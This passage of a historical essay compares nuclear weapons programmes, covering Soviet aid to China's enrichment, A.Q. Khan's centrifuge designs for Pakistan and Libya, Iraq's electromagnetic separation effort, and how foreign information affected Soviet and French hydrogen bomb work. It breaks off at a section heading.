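The Lanzhou plant had no uranium gas to enrich. The Soviet Union had promised the first supply, but in June 1960 it refused even to explain how to make the gas. Within months, two Chinese institutes built small, improvised production lines while work continued on a full-size factory. Officials called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse". By October 1963 the line near Beijing had made 18.5 tons of the gas, which became Lanzhou's first feed. The full-size factory made its first delivery only in February 1964, so the improvised line may have saved up to ten months.

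From December 1961 the Chinese operators treated the pipes against corrosion, wrote procedures and practiced for accidents. They started the first machines in April 1963 and had weapon-grade uranium nine months later. The first Soviet diffusion plant had still not reached that grade after about two years. The Chinese plant was smaller and used machines whose faults Soviet engineers had already dealt with.

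Work on the bomb began in earnest in 1960. The designers spent more than a year repeating their calculations and borrowed a firing range outside Beijing from army engineers to test explosives. According to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translation, by the end of 1962 they had a fairly systematic understanding of how an enriched-uranium implosion bomb would behave. They still had to test models and draw up the engineering design. That December the government approved a test for 1964.

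| Chinese program | Date |
|---|---|
| Decision to build the bomb | 15 January 1955 |
| Construction begins at Lanzhou | Spring 1958 |
| First weapon-grade uranium | 14 January 1964 |
| First bomb core | May 1964 |
| Test | 16 October 1964 |

The wait between finishing the design and having the uranium for it is harder to estimate for China than for Britain. The design was still unfinished at the end of 1962, and the first core was ready 17 months later, so the wait was shorter than 17 months. Model tests and engineering must have taken up a good part of 1963. A wait of up to a year seems possible, but there may have been none, since the test came five months after the first core. During those months the plant reached full operation and workers made a second core as a backup. However good its design was, China could not have tested a bomb before the spring of 1964, because it did not have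 enough uranium until then.

### What Soviet help was worth

The missing sample bomb probably delayed the test by a few months at most. If it had arrived in June 1959, the designers might have finished by 1961 or 1962, but they would then have had to wait for enriched uranium from Lanzhou. China would have saved a good deal of scientific work, and some of the scientists might have moved to help at the uranium plants.

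The withdrawal of the advisers caused a longer delay. The agreements had set an optimistic completion date of 1959 or 1960 for the projects, but the Soviet letter of June 1959 still implied that China might have fissile material as early as mid-1961. China got it about two and a half years later than that. Some of this delay came from the economic crisis of the early 1960s, which forced China to cut back construction, so the withdrawal delayed the program by at most about two and a half years.

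Without the Soviet diffusion machines, China would have had to rely on plutonium. By Zhang's dates, its reactor started in October 1966 and its pilot separation plant in 1968, which suggests a first test in about 1968. But the ministry would not have suspended the reactor if it had needed the plutonium, which might then have come a year or two earlier. The second-hand machines therefore saved China roughly two to four years, far more than the sample bomb could have.

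Soviet help as a whole was worth more than that, because it also included training, prospecting and early work on the reactor. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without it. Soviet leaders and scientists went further, claiming they had shortened the program by at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure and argues that foreign aid hindered China in the longer term. The figure seems too high, since it implies a first test in 1979 or later. China built a second diffusion plant in four years without Soviet advisers and opened it in 1970, although its engineers had learned the work at Lanzhou. But the claim that aid hindered China does not fit the first bomb, whose uranium came from Soviet machines.

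## Pakistan, Iraq and Libya: designs, documents and bought equipment

Pakistan, Iraq and Libya had to put together their enrichment plants from documents, published research and purchased equipment, whereas China got most of a plant from a friendly government. Pakistan had weapon-grade uranium about seven years after its chief engineer brought home the centrifuge designs, by his own account. Iraq was still installing machines when the Gulf War stopped it in 1991, and Libya gave up in 2003 without enriching any uranium.

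### How the centrifuge reached Western Europe

Pakistan and Libya used centrifuges descended from a machine that captured specialists developed in the Soviet Union. The German physicist Max Steenbeck led the group at Sukhumi that worked on it after the war, and Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, ran many of the experiments. Their centrifuge was lighter and simpler than the one the Americans had abandoned in 1942. Soviet engineers took over the design in the early 1950s and needed about ten more years to open an industrial plant.

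When Zippe went home in 1956, the Soviet authorities would not let him take any papers. He soon realized that Western researchers were behind the Sukhumi group. From 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, then returned to West Germany to develop it further. One experienced man had taken about two years to transfer the basic design.

A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than a diffusion plant, and its owners can start small and add machines later, which also makes it easier to hide. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge research secret. In 1971 the two countries and Britain founded Urenco, a company to enrich uranium for power stations.

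### What Khan took from Urenco

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, moved to a suburb of Amsterdam in May 1972 and joined an engineering consultancy. The consultancy worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, according to an excerpt from David Albright's *Peddling Peril* on Simon & Schuster's website. Five months before Khan's move, Pakistan had lost a war to India and, with it, the territory where half its population lived. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto.

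Khan's job included translating technical documents, so he saw much more than a metallurgist normally would. The Nuclear Museum writes that he returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs. He also knew which European companies could make the parts and had spent more than three years among people who built centrifuges.

It may be too simple to say that Khan stole the designs. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021) publishes a British government file on Urenco and Khan that runs to about October 1979. Its author had previously written that Khan stole the technology, but warns that the details in the file do not fit the accepted history. A Dutch court convicted Khan in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. How Khan got the designs matters less here than that Pakistan had them by 1976.

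### Seven years to weapon-grade uranium

Khan first worked for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission but quarreled with its managers. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, which built its enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. According to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the laboratory adapted its first centrifuge from a German design (Dutch in other accounts) and first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, only 20 months after it opened.

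To turn a few working machines into a plant, Pakistan had to run large numbers of centrifuges together in a cascade, in which each machine passes slightly richer gas on to the next. In an interview quoted in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009), Khan said that Kahuta reached 90 percent enrichment in early 1983. By his account, the step from first enrichment to weapon grade took almost five years, more than twice as long as the step before it. Khan also said that on 10 December 1984 he wrote to General Zia-ul-Haq, then Pakistan's ruler, that a weapon was ready and could be exploded at a week's notice.

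These dates come from Khan, who liked to take credit. His rivals at the Atomic Energy Commission also worked on the bomb, and the Carnegie Endowment credits them with Pakistan's first generation of weapons. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, two weeks after India's tests, so there was no explosion in 1984 to confirm his letter.

The designs probably saved Pakistan several years of research, since the Europeans had worked on centrifuges for about a decade before Urenco opened its first plants. But Pakistan might eventually have built centrifuges without them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that most states could build the basic machine of the 1960s even without foreign help.

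### The reported Chinese design

American officials have long believed that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb in the early 1980s, reportedly a uranium implosion bomb of the kind China tested in the 1960s. Khan later wrote that China had done so, but neither government has confirmed it.

The date of any such gift matters because of when the uranium was ready. The Atomic Energy Commission says it successfully tested a bomb without a fissile core in March 1983, about when Kahuta first enriched uranium to weapon grade. Kahuta still had to make enough for a bomb. If Khan's letter of December 1984 roughly marks when it had enough, the designers had up to 21 months to spare. The Chinese design would then have brought the bomb forward only if it had saved them more time than that. It may well have made them more confident that the bomb would work, which mattered more because Pakistan did not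 plan an early test.

Khan also wrote that China had supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. That would have saved Pakistan much more time, because a lack of enriched uranium was holding up its program.

### Iraq turns to an old American method

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack started a secret weapons program, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. Her account challenges the common assumption that the attack set Iraq back. USC Dornsife quotes her as calling the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the attack caused a long delay, partly because the reactor was badly suited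 to making plutonium.

In 1982 Iraq began work on electromagnetic separation, the method that had supplied much of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had largely abandoned it after the war because diffusion was cheaper, and the Soviet Union had used it only as a finishing step. The inspectors Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, write that the Iraqis started with unclassified Manhattan Project data and then built several generations of prototypes. Iraq also had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power for the machines.

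The choice also helped keep the program secret, because almost nobody abroad was looking for such an old-fashioned method. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error. Some experts found it hard to believe even after inspectors had begun to uncover the project.

Iraq also explored centrifuges, gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment and lasers. The Manhattan Project had also pursued several methods in case some failed, but Iraq knew from the start which ones had worked. According to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*, Iraqi scientists kept working on their preferred technologies even when these produced no results.

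### What the inspectors found in Iraq

After the Gulf War the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and put the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in charge of nuclear inspections. The agency normally checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Iraq at first declared that it had nothing to hide. In June 1991 Iraqi guards shot at inspectors who had photographed a convoy of about a hundred trucks carrying equipment away from a military compound. In September inspectors found a large store of technical reports in Baghdad. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the program, fled to Jordan in August 1995, and Iraq then handed over many more papers.

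Davis and Kay estimated in 1992 that Iraq's program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and might have cost $5 to 10 billion. In 2001 Dillon and Baute put the cost at more than $3 billion in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $14 billion in 1990 prices, so by these estimates Iraq spent between about a fifth and three quarters as much. Britain had built a bomb for a sixth to a quarter of the American cost.

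Iraq's main separation plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, produced only about 600 grams of uranium, far below weapon grade. Researchers also separated about six grams of plutonium, half of it in breach of Iraq's treaty obligations. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) reports no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

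These figures understate what the program could do, because most of the money had gone into unfinished plants. The Tarmiya complex alone was going to cost $2 to 3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy of it at Ash Sharqat, in the north. Other parts of the program already worked. According to IAEA conclusions reprinted by the Acronym Institute, Iraq had made industrial quantities of the uranium compounds that feed an enrichment plant.

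### How close Iraq was

Davis and Kay's article put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough uranium for a bomb, which seems optimistic. Engineers had started installing the 70 large separators planned for Tarmiya in January 1990, at about one a month, and 8 were running when the war began a year later. At that pace the last one would have started in early 1996. The engineers would probably have sped up, since they were already assembling 17 more, and they didn't need all 70 to make enough uranium for a first bomb. But the 8 were running well below their planned performance.

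Braut-Hegghammer (2016) thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in August 1990. This estimate fits the state of the plant better. Dillon and Baute calculate that both plants, once complete, could have supplied uranium for about one bomb a year.

The bomb design was unfinished too. Iraq had made significant progress on implosion, and its designers completed a report on the basic design in July 1990. But Iraq told inspectors that it had never made engineering drawings or a realistic model, or set up experiments to check the options its designers had calculated. The IAEA found these denials irritating and somewhat implausible, but decided they made little difference. The factory intended to make the bombs was still under construction in January 1991.

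After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash program to build one bomb from the enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, which the IAEA had been inspecting. Using this fuel would have let Iraq bypass its separation plants almost entirely. Part of the fuel needed further enrichment, so Iraq planned a small centrifuge cascade. But it had only ever made a single centrifuge work, and the war ended the program.

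Published information can also slow a program, as it did in Iraq's centrifuge project. The engineers began with an early type that the technical literature described well, though industrial countries had abandoned it years before in favor of Zippe's. They got the newer type to work only with specialists and materials from abroad. In October 1990 an Iraqi intelligence memo reported that Khan was offering a bomb design and help with enrichment. (The Nuclear Museum says that UN officials discovered this memo in 1990, but UN inspections in Iraq did not begin until 1991.) The Iraqis suspected a trap, as Beria had in 1941, and the Gulf War began before they had determined whether it was one.

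The value of the American publications is harder to judge. They gave Iraq a method that was sure to work and some data to start from, but almost eight years passed between Iraq's first work in 1982 and the first installation at Tarmiya. The Americans ran their first large electromagnetic unit in 1943, less than two years after beginning serious work on the method. However, they had far more money and people and no need to hide, whereas Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988.

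### Libya's purchases

In 1973, Libya set up an atomic energy agency and tried to buy 20 electromagnetic separation machines from a French company. The French government blocked the sale, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. In the early 1980s, Libya hired a foreign centrifuge expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm. He left in 1992 without producing a working centrifuge.

Meanwhile Khan had begun to sell what he knew. In January 1984, when, by his own account, Pakistan did not yet have a bomb, he met a senior Libyan official, explained what an enrichment program required, and offered to sell the technology. The Libyans declined. They told inspectors that they had lacked the skilled people and that the scientific and industrial demands were too great. Their assessment was accurate, but later officials did not share it, which cost Libya money.

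The table lists what Libya acquired afterward and its earlier purchase of ore. It comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's closing report on Libya.

| When | What Libya acquired | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1981 | 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate | Nearly all of it stayed in storage |
| 1986 | A plant for processing uranium, in modules | Workers partly assembled it; it never ran |
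| Mid- to late 1980s | Detailed drawings for four other nuclear facilities | The most sensitive parts were missing; Libya built none of them |
| January 1991 | Centrifuge drawings and some parts, from Khan | A UN embargo stalled the deal in 1992 |
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more | One machine passed a test by October 2000 |
| 2000–2001 | About 2 tonnes of uranium gas | Libya says it never used the gas in a test |
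| 2001–2002 | Documents on bomb design and manufacture | Inspectors found no sign of any work on them |
| From December 2002 | Parts for an order of 10,000 advanced centrifuges | The rotating parts never came |

Libya also had no plant to turn uranium ore into more gas for centrifuges, although it had bought plenty of ore and ordered a huge number of centrifuges.

Pakistan and Libya had closely related designs from Khan, so their different results are unusually informative. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan had to build its own centrifuges, yet it enriched uranium 20 months after it opened. Libya received 20 centrifuges already assembled and took more than three years to test one successfully. By April 2002 it had started three small cascades but completed none, and it then packed up the equipment to move it for security reasons. Pakistan had engineers who could learn from Khan directly, while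 Libya was only his customer.

The documents on the bomb had even less effect. Press reports said some of the pages were in Chinese and the design seemed to be the one Pakistan was said to have received. The IAEA says only that it identified the likely origin and route of most of the sensitive information. Its inspectors visited military laboratories and workshops and concluded that Libya could neither design nor manufacture the components of a bomb. Libya also had no enriched uranium to put in one.

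Parts of this history rely on Libya's own statements. Its first account, in 2003, left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, and it disclosed them only after members of his network told the IAEA about them in 2007. The agency describes many of Libya's statements as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little evidence to confirm a claim but none against it.

### The Khan network

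Libya was the network's most ambitious known customer. Khan had allegedly made a deal with Iran in 1987, and he also supplied North Korea. The knowledge of centrifuges came from a single source, but for Libya, Khan's intermediaries passed work to companies and workshops in other countries. The IAEA traced the network's business to 13 countries in Europe, Asia and Africa.

In October 2003 Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts from a ship on its way to Libya. The American government called this a success and said it had contributed to Libya's decision to disarm. But Arms Control Today reports, citing IAEA officials, that another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship escaped notice. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its program. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, received a pardon, and later retracted the confession.

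Inspectors also found that members of the network held more information about bombs than Libya had received, some of it more up to date. Much of it was electronic, which seriously concerned the IAEA because such files are easy to copy.

### Why only Pakistan succeeded

Industry is part of the answer, but Pakistan was not an industrial power in 1976. It was also poorer than Iraq and Libya, which both had oil.

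In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) argues that weapons programs often fail without anyone stopping them. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), he gives bad management as the main reason. Most countries that sought the bomb before about 1970 had professional bureaucracies that let scientists work to a high standard. Most later ones have been what he calls "neo-patrimonial" states, where political loyalty counts for more than competence. Iraq and Libya are two of his examples.

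The evidence that Hussein Kamel held back Iraq's program is mixed. According to a 2013 Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book, the project was slowly making headway in the 1980s until Kamel took it over and throttled it. But Dillon and Baute date his takeover of the main project to the beginning of 1989, and Tarmiya received its first separators a year later. According to Good Authority, Kamel also broke one of Saddam Hussein's firmest rules by seeking sensitive help from abroad, and foreign help got the centrifuge working. He probably did waste money and frighten people. Braut-Hegghammer also finds "gross inefficiencies" in the program, yet judges that it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade after the Israeli attack.

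Personal rule alone does not doom a nuclear program, since Beria threatened his managers with prison and still delivered a bomb. Pakistan was under military rule from 1977, and Khan ran Kahuta largely as he pleased, but he had steady support from competent officials. In *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, Khan describes a board of three senior civil servants that Bhutto set up to help the project, and says that one of them, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, backed it for 17 years. In Libya, by contrast, the organizations in charge changed repeatedly between 1986 and 2003, and the government lost many of its records in that time.

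Libya's shortage of skilled people was probably the greater handicap. The country depended on foreigners even for routine work, and during its short war with Egypt in 1977, the Egyptian staff of its nuclear establishment in effect went on strike. Iraq had no such shortage. Its scientific leader, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, had studied in Manchester and London, and Davis and Kay thought highly of the engineers and physicists they interviewed. In 1998 the IAEA still regarded those people as a considerable resource, although their plants were gone. The review of Braut-Hegghammer's book in The New York Review of Books likewise contrasts Libya, which had only money, with Iraq, which had money and scientists. It adds that the leaders of both countries were ambivalent about nuclear weapons and put the survival of their regimes first.

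All three countries bought from foreign suppliers, but Libya depended on them most. Pakistan and Iraq learned to make many parts themselves, while Libya ordered nearly everything, so a supplier that failed to deliver the rotating parts could hold up the whole plant. Libya acquired a precision workshop in late 2001, apparently to become less dependent, but its program ended two years later.

Outside interference affected the three programs unequally. The United States cut off economic aid to Pakistan in April 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it needed Pakistan's help there. It did not cut off aid over the bomb again until 1990. Export controls slowed some of Pakistan's purchases but did not stop it from building the plant. Kemp found that today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programs either, according to MIT News. Libya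 lost the French machines in 1973 and its first deal with Khan in 1992, when the UN imposed an embargo over the bombing of an airliner at Lockerbie. But the foreign expert had already failed for a decade before the embargo, and the worst delays with the assembled centrifuges came after Libya had received them.

Iraq's program is different because a war destroyed its plants while it was still making progress. Better management, or a decision in 1982 to concentrate on one method, might have produced a bomb before 1991. But if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, its program would probably have become another slow and expensive success, and historians would have had less reason to ask what was wrong with it.

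## The hydrogen bomb: when information from abroad misled or helped

Most of the programs described so far had to wait for fissile material. A country building a hydrogen bomb usually had fissile material and a working fission bomb already, but did not know how to make the new weapon work. Information from abroad could therefore have helped much more. But the Soviet Union learned of a concept that did not work, and France received a correct hint only after one of its own physicists had found the answer.

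A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. It needs a fission bomb to start the reaction, but it can be far more powerful than any fission bomb. The first American concept, the "classical Super", was to heat one part of the fuel and let the reaction spread through the rest. The physicist Edward Teller promoted it from 1942, but in 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that it would not work. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a workable alternative, the two-stage bomb, in which a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952 in an explosion code-named Mike, equal to more than ten million tons of TNT.

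### What Fuchs passed on

According to *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997), Soviet intelligence obtained its first concrete description of the Super in September 1945. That November, Beria's officers took Yakov Terletsky to question Niels Bohr, and one question was about a superbomb. Bohr replied that a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". He was wrong, but his answer did little harm. Goncharov, who worked on Soviet hydrogen bombs, thinks it encouraged the project's leaders to concentrate on the fission bomb, which they needed first anyway. In June 1946, Yakov Zeldovich and a few other theorists began to study a version of the Super that they called the Tube.

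De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, reports that the intelligence officer Vladimir Barkovsky collected further papers from Klaus Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. Beria gave Kurchatov and Vannikov two or three days to assess them. On 10 June the government ordered the Physics Institute in Moscow to set up a second group of theorists, under Igor Tamm. The group included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov.

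Wellerstein (2013), in *The Spy, the Human Computer, and the H-bomb*, concludes from the Soviet documents that these papers did not describe a workable bomb, and that it is unclear whether they saved any time. But they convinced the Soviet leadership that the Americans were making serious progress, which led to a dedicated program. They had a quicker effect than Fuchs's reports on the fission bomb because by 1948 nobody in Moscow doubted what American laboratories could do, and adding a few theorists cost far less than building a reactor.

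### Seven years on the Tube

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote a secret history of the American program in 1952. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) obtained a partly declassified copy for *The H-Bomb*. Bethe argued that every important point of the 1946 concept, which Fuchs knew, had turned out to be wrong. If the Soviets had relied on it, he added, "they would have wasted a lot of effort".

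Soviet physicists worked on the Tube, their version of the Super, for about seven and a half years. KB-11 kept it in its plans until the end of 1953, three years after American calculations had shown that the Super was a failure. It is less clear how much of that time they lost because of Fuchs. American physicists had pursued the same concept for eight years without any spies to mislead them, so Soviet physicists might well have made the mistake on their own. The effort was also small at first, since only Zeldovich's group worked on the Tube until 1948.

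The 1948 papers also helped the Soviet Union find a different design. Tamm's group was supposed to check and improve the calculations for the Tube, but within months Sakharov proposed another kind of bomb, the Sloika, or "layer cake". Stalin approved its development on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after President Truman had publicly ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. As in August 1945, public news from America prompted a major Soviet decision. Hirsch and Mathews say that the exposure of Fuchs influenced Truman's further order in March for an all-out program. American officials feared that Fuchs had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb, although neither country yet knew how to build one.

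### From the Sloika to the two-stage bomb

KB-11 tested the Sloika on 12 August 1953. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it, but the Mike device was far too heavy for that. American experts have often denied that the Sloika was a true hydrogen bomb, because most of its energy came from fission and designers could not scale it up indefinitely. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, reply that most of Mike's energy came from fission too. The limit on size was a more serious objection, and by mid-1954 Soviet designers were running into it.

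In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote a memo about using a fission bomb to compress a Sloika, but had not yet found a good way to do it. The answer came in March or April. On 22 November 1955 an aircraft dropped the first Soviet two-stage bomb, which was four times as powerful as the Sloika even though the designers had reduced its yield.

De Geer thinks that Sakharov's attachment to the Sloika delayed this breakthrough, much as Teller's attachment to the Super had delayed the American one. He has a point, because Sakharov had suggested compressing a Sloika with an additional fission charge in January 1949 and then left the idea alone for five years. Wellerstein and Geist see the Sloika as a step toward the two-stage bomb, since the January 1954 memo made it the second stage. Work on the Sloika had also given KB-11 tested calculation methods and a supply of fusion fuel. The United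 States, by contrast, did not have enough of the fuel it needed for deliverable bombs until the spring of 1954. So the Sloika may have delayed the idea but made it quicker to carry out.

### Did the answer come from Fuchs or from fallout?

Fuchs's 1948 papers did contain part of the answer. In 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed using radiation from a fission bomb to compress a small amount of fusion fuel. Teller raised this in his 1952 reply to Bethe, arguing that the old concept was not very different from the new one. Both men had a stake in the argument, because those who had opposed Teller's work after the war would look reckless if Fuchs had given away something valuable and sensible if he had not.

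Fuchs and von Neumann meant their 1946 proposal only as a better way to ignite the Super, though Goncharov calls it the prototype of the American two-stage bomb. Wellerstein argues that the real breakthrough was to give up the Super altogether. The Soviet physicists who read the papers did not see what else the idea could do, and few were allowed to read them. Zeldovich was the only member of his group with access, and officials gave Tamm only an excerpt of nuclear data. The Americans had the whole proposal in their files and took five years to see its importance. Zeldovich may have remembered something useful from the papers in 1954, but there is no sign that he did.

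Hirsch and Mathews suggested a different source, the radioactive debris from Mike. Bethe told them that skilled scientists could have learned from the debris that the bomb had strongly compressed its fuel. He thought such scientists would have needed about three years to work this out and build a bomb, which was the time between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955. Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had worried before the Mike test that it would help the Soviets in this way.

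American scientists learned a good deal from Soviet debris. A panel that included Bethe analyzed the fallout from the Sloika within weeks and found that it was not a two-stage bomb. Teller had proposed a similar layered bomb in 1946, so the panel was looking for something it already understood, and discovering an unfamiliar design would have been harder. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, argues that the evidence Hirsch and Mathews had in mind would not have been enough alone, though other traces in the debris could have supplied what was missing. Carson Mark, who took over from Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted that the Soviets could have worked out the design from debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*.

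A Russian physics journal translated Hirsch and Mathews's article in 1991 to prompt a response from Soviet weapon designers. Yulii Khariton and two colleagues responded five years later, after secrecy rules had loosened, in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996). Dates now known from Soviet records make the fallout theory unlikely. Between March and June 1954, Soviet scientists carried out their first comprehensive study of radioactive dust from American tests. The study began at least 16 months after Mike and dealt with a new American test series. The designers had their idea by April, before the study was finished.

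According to Wellerstein and Geist, Soviet scientists were still unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle even after developing their own. They would have known if they had learned the principle from American debris or a spy. Their uncertainty also counts against the claim, in a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, that another spy at Los Alamos gave the secret away. *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (Physics Today, 2008) reported that historians called that case sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist add that Russian intelligence would probably have claimed the credit by now, because that would have diminished Sakharov, who became a prominent dissident.

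The American tests may have helped the Soviets simply by being so large. In February 1954 the chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee publicly described Mike's destructive power, and the American test of 1 March injured the crew of a distant Japanese fishing boat. Anyone at KB-11 could conclude that a much better design than the Sloika existed. The January memo shows that the designers were already looking for one, but they now had a strong reason not to settle for a bigger Sloika.

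De Geer also reports a claim that information flowed the other way. Arnold Kramish, the physicist who had compared the editions of the Smyth Report, believed that Ulam got his idea from an intelligence report Kramish had shown him about Soviet compression experiments. No other evidence seems to support this, and Goncharov traces the idea to Ulam's earlier work on fission bombs.

### France and the British hint

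France tested its first fission bomb on 13 February 1960 but did not test a hydrogen bomb until 24 August 1968. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) gives an insider's account of the delay. Pierre Billaud directed the weapons laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 until 1966, when he lost the job under political pressure for results. He knew the work well, but he also had a reputation to defend.

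By 1965 the French designers knew three things that the Americans had not known in 1948: that hydrogen bombs worked, which fuel they used, and roughly how large and heavy the American bombs stored in Europe were. They also had powerful American computers, but they could not work out how to make the fuel burn efficiently. The defense ministry was partly to blame, because it wanted fission weapons first and refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research. In January 1966 President Charles de Gaulle, alarmed that China might build a hydrogen bomb before France, demanded a test by 1968.

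In early April 1967 Michel Carayol, a physicist at Limeil, independently arrived at the same basic idea as Teller and Ulam. He described it in a very short paper and did little to promote it. Most of his colleagues paid it little attention, and Billaud regrets that he was one of them. At a meeting on 4 and 5 September the research director, Jean Viard, scheduled three tests for the following summer, one of Carayol's design and two of designs by Luc Dagens that would have performed poorly.

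Meanwhile, Sir William Cook, who had directed British hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, had been talking to the French military attaché, André Thoulouze, at embassy parties in London. On 19 September Thoulouze brought a brief technical message from Cook to Paris. Paul Bonnet, the deputy head of the French weapons organization, saw at once that the message supported Carayol's design. Two days later the organization redirected its test program to that design but also planned another device in case the British were misleading it.

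Billaud was not at the 19 September meeting and heard about it from Viard. He publicly identified Cook as the source in 1996, after a French journalist had learned of the British information and was preparing to present it as a spy story. Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that Cook acted with official approval, because Britain wanted de Gaulle to let it join the Common Market. They base this on what people at the meeting told Billaud, not on British documents.

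Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months. As one of the designers, he had a reason to play it down, but his estimate is supported by the fact that a test of Carayol's design was already scheduled when the hint arrived. However, he assumes that this test would have succeeded. If it had failed because of an ordinary fault, the French might have lost faith in the design and needed another year.

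Billaud and Journé write that without Carayol's paper, the French would have struggled to understand Cook's message and might have suspected a trick. The same message sent in 1965 could have saved more than a year, but only if the French had believed it.

### Britain and China

Britain and China also began their hydrogen bomb programs knowing that such a bomb was possible. The table uses Billaud and Journé's dates, except that it counts the Soviet two-stage bomb instead of the Sloika. The Sloika came just under four years after RDS-1.

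| Country | First fission test | First hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

France took longer than the United States to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, even though the United States had not known whether a hydrogen bomb would work. Knowing that it was feasible was evidently not enough when the French government did not want to pay for the research. Bethe called China's speed a puzzle. According to Billaud and Journé, China had put a lot of effort into the hydrogen bomb from the start of its program. That may explain part of its speed, since the interval between its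 first atomic and hydrogen bomb tests leaves out the earlier work.

Britain may have had more help than China. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists had said they got the key idea from debris the United States had shared with them from the Soviet test of November 1955. If so, this is the best example of fallout revealing a design. But the first British test came only 18 months later, half the time Bethe thought such work should take. Perhaps the British were already close, and the debris confirmed what they suspected.

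### What the right idea would have been worth

Once designers had the right idea, they tested it in less than two years. The United States took about 21 months from Ulam's proposal, the Soviet Union about 20 months from the spring of 1954, and France 16 months from Carayol's paper, although it neglected the paper for five of them. Finding the idea had taken about nine years in the United States, more than eight in the Soviet Union, and seven in France, counting from its first fission test.

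A clear explanation of the two-stage bomb could therefore have saved years, perhaps more than all the spies together saved on RDS-1, but its value would have depended on when it arrived. In March 1948 the Soviet Union was 17 months from testing the fission bomb it would need to set off a hydrogen bomb. If the explanation had come in 1950, the designers might have had a two-stage bomb ready by August 1953, when they had enough fusion fuel for the Sloika. They actually tested one more than two years later.

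Information is most useful when it is correct, its recipients have reason to believe it, and a missing idea is holding them up. The Soviet leadership took Fuchs's papers seriously in 1948, but the concept in them was wrong. The French could believe Cook's message in 1967 because they already had the idea. Britain may have come closest to meeting all three conditions, if Bethe's account of the Soviet debris is right.

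## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The United States, the first country to build an atomic bomb, took two and a half years to go from approving full-scale plants to its first test. Every follower took longer, although all of them knew that a bomb would work and some knew far more. The best-informed followers were not always the fastest. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took longer than the Soviet Union or France.

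### The timetables side by side

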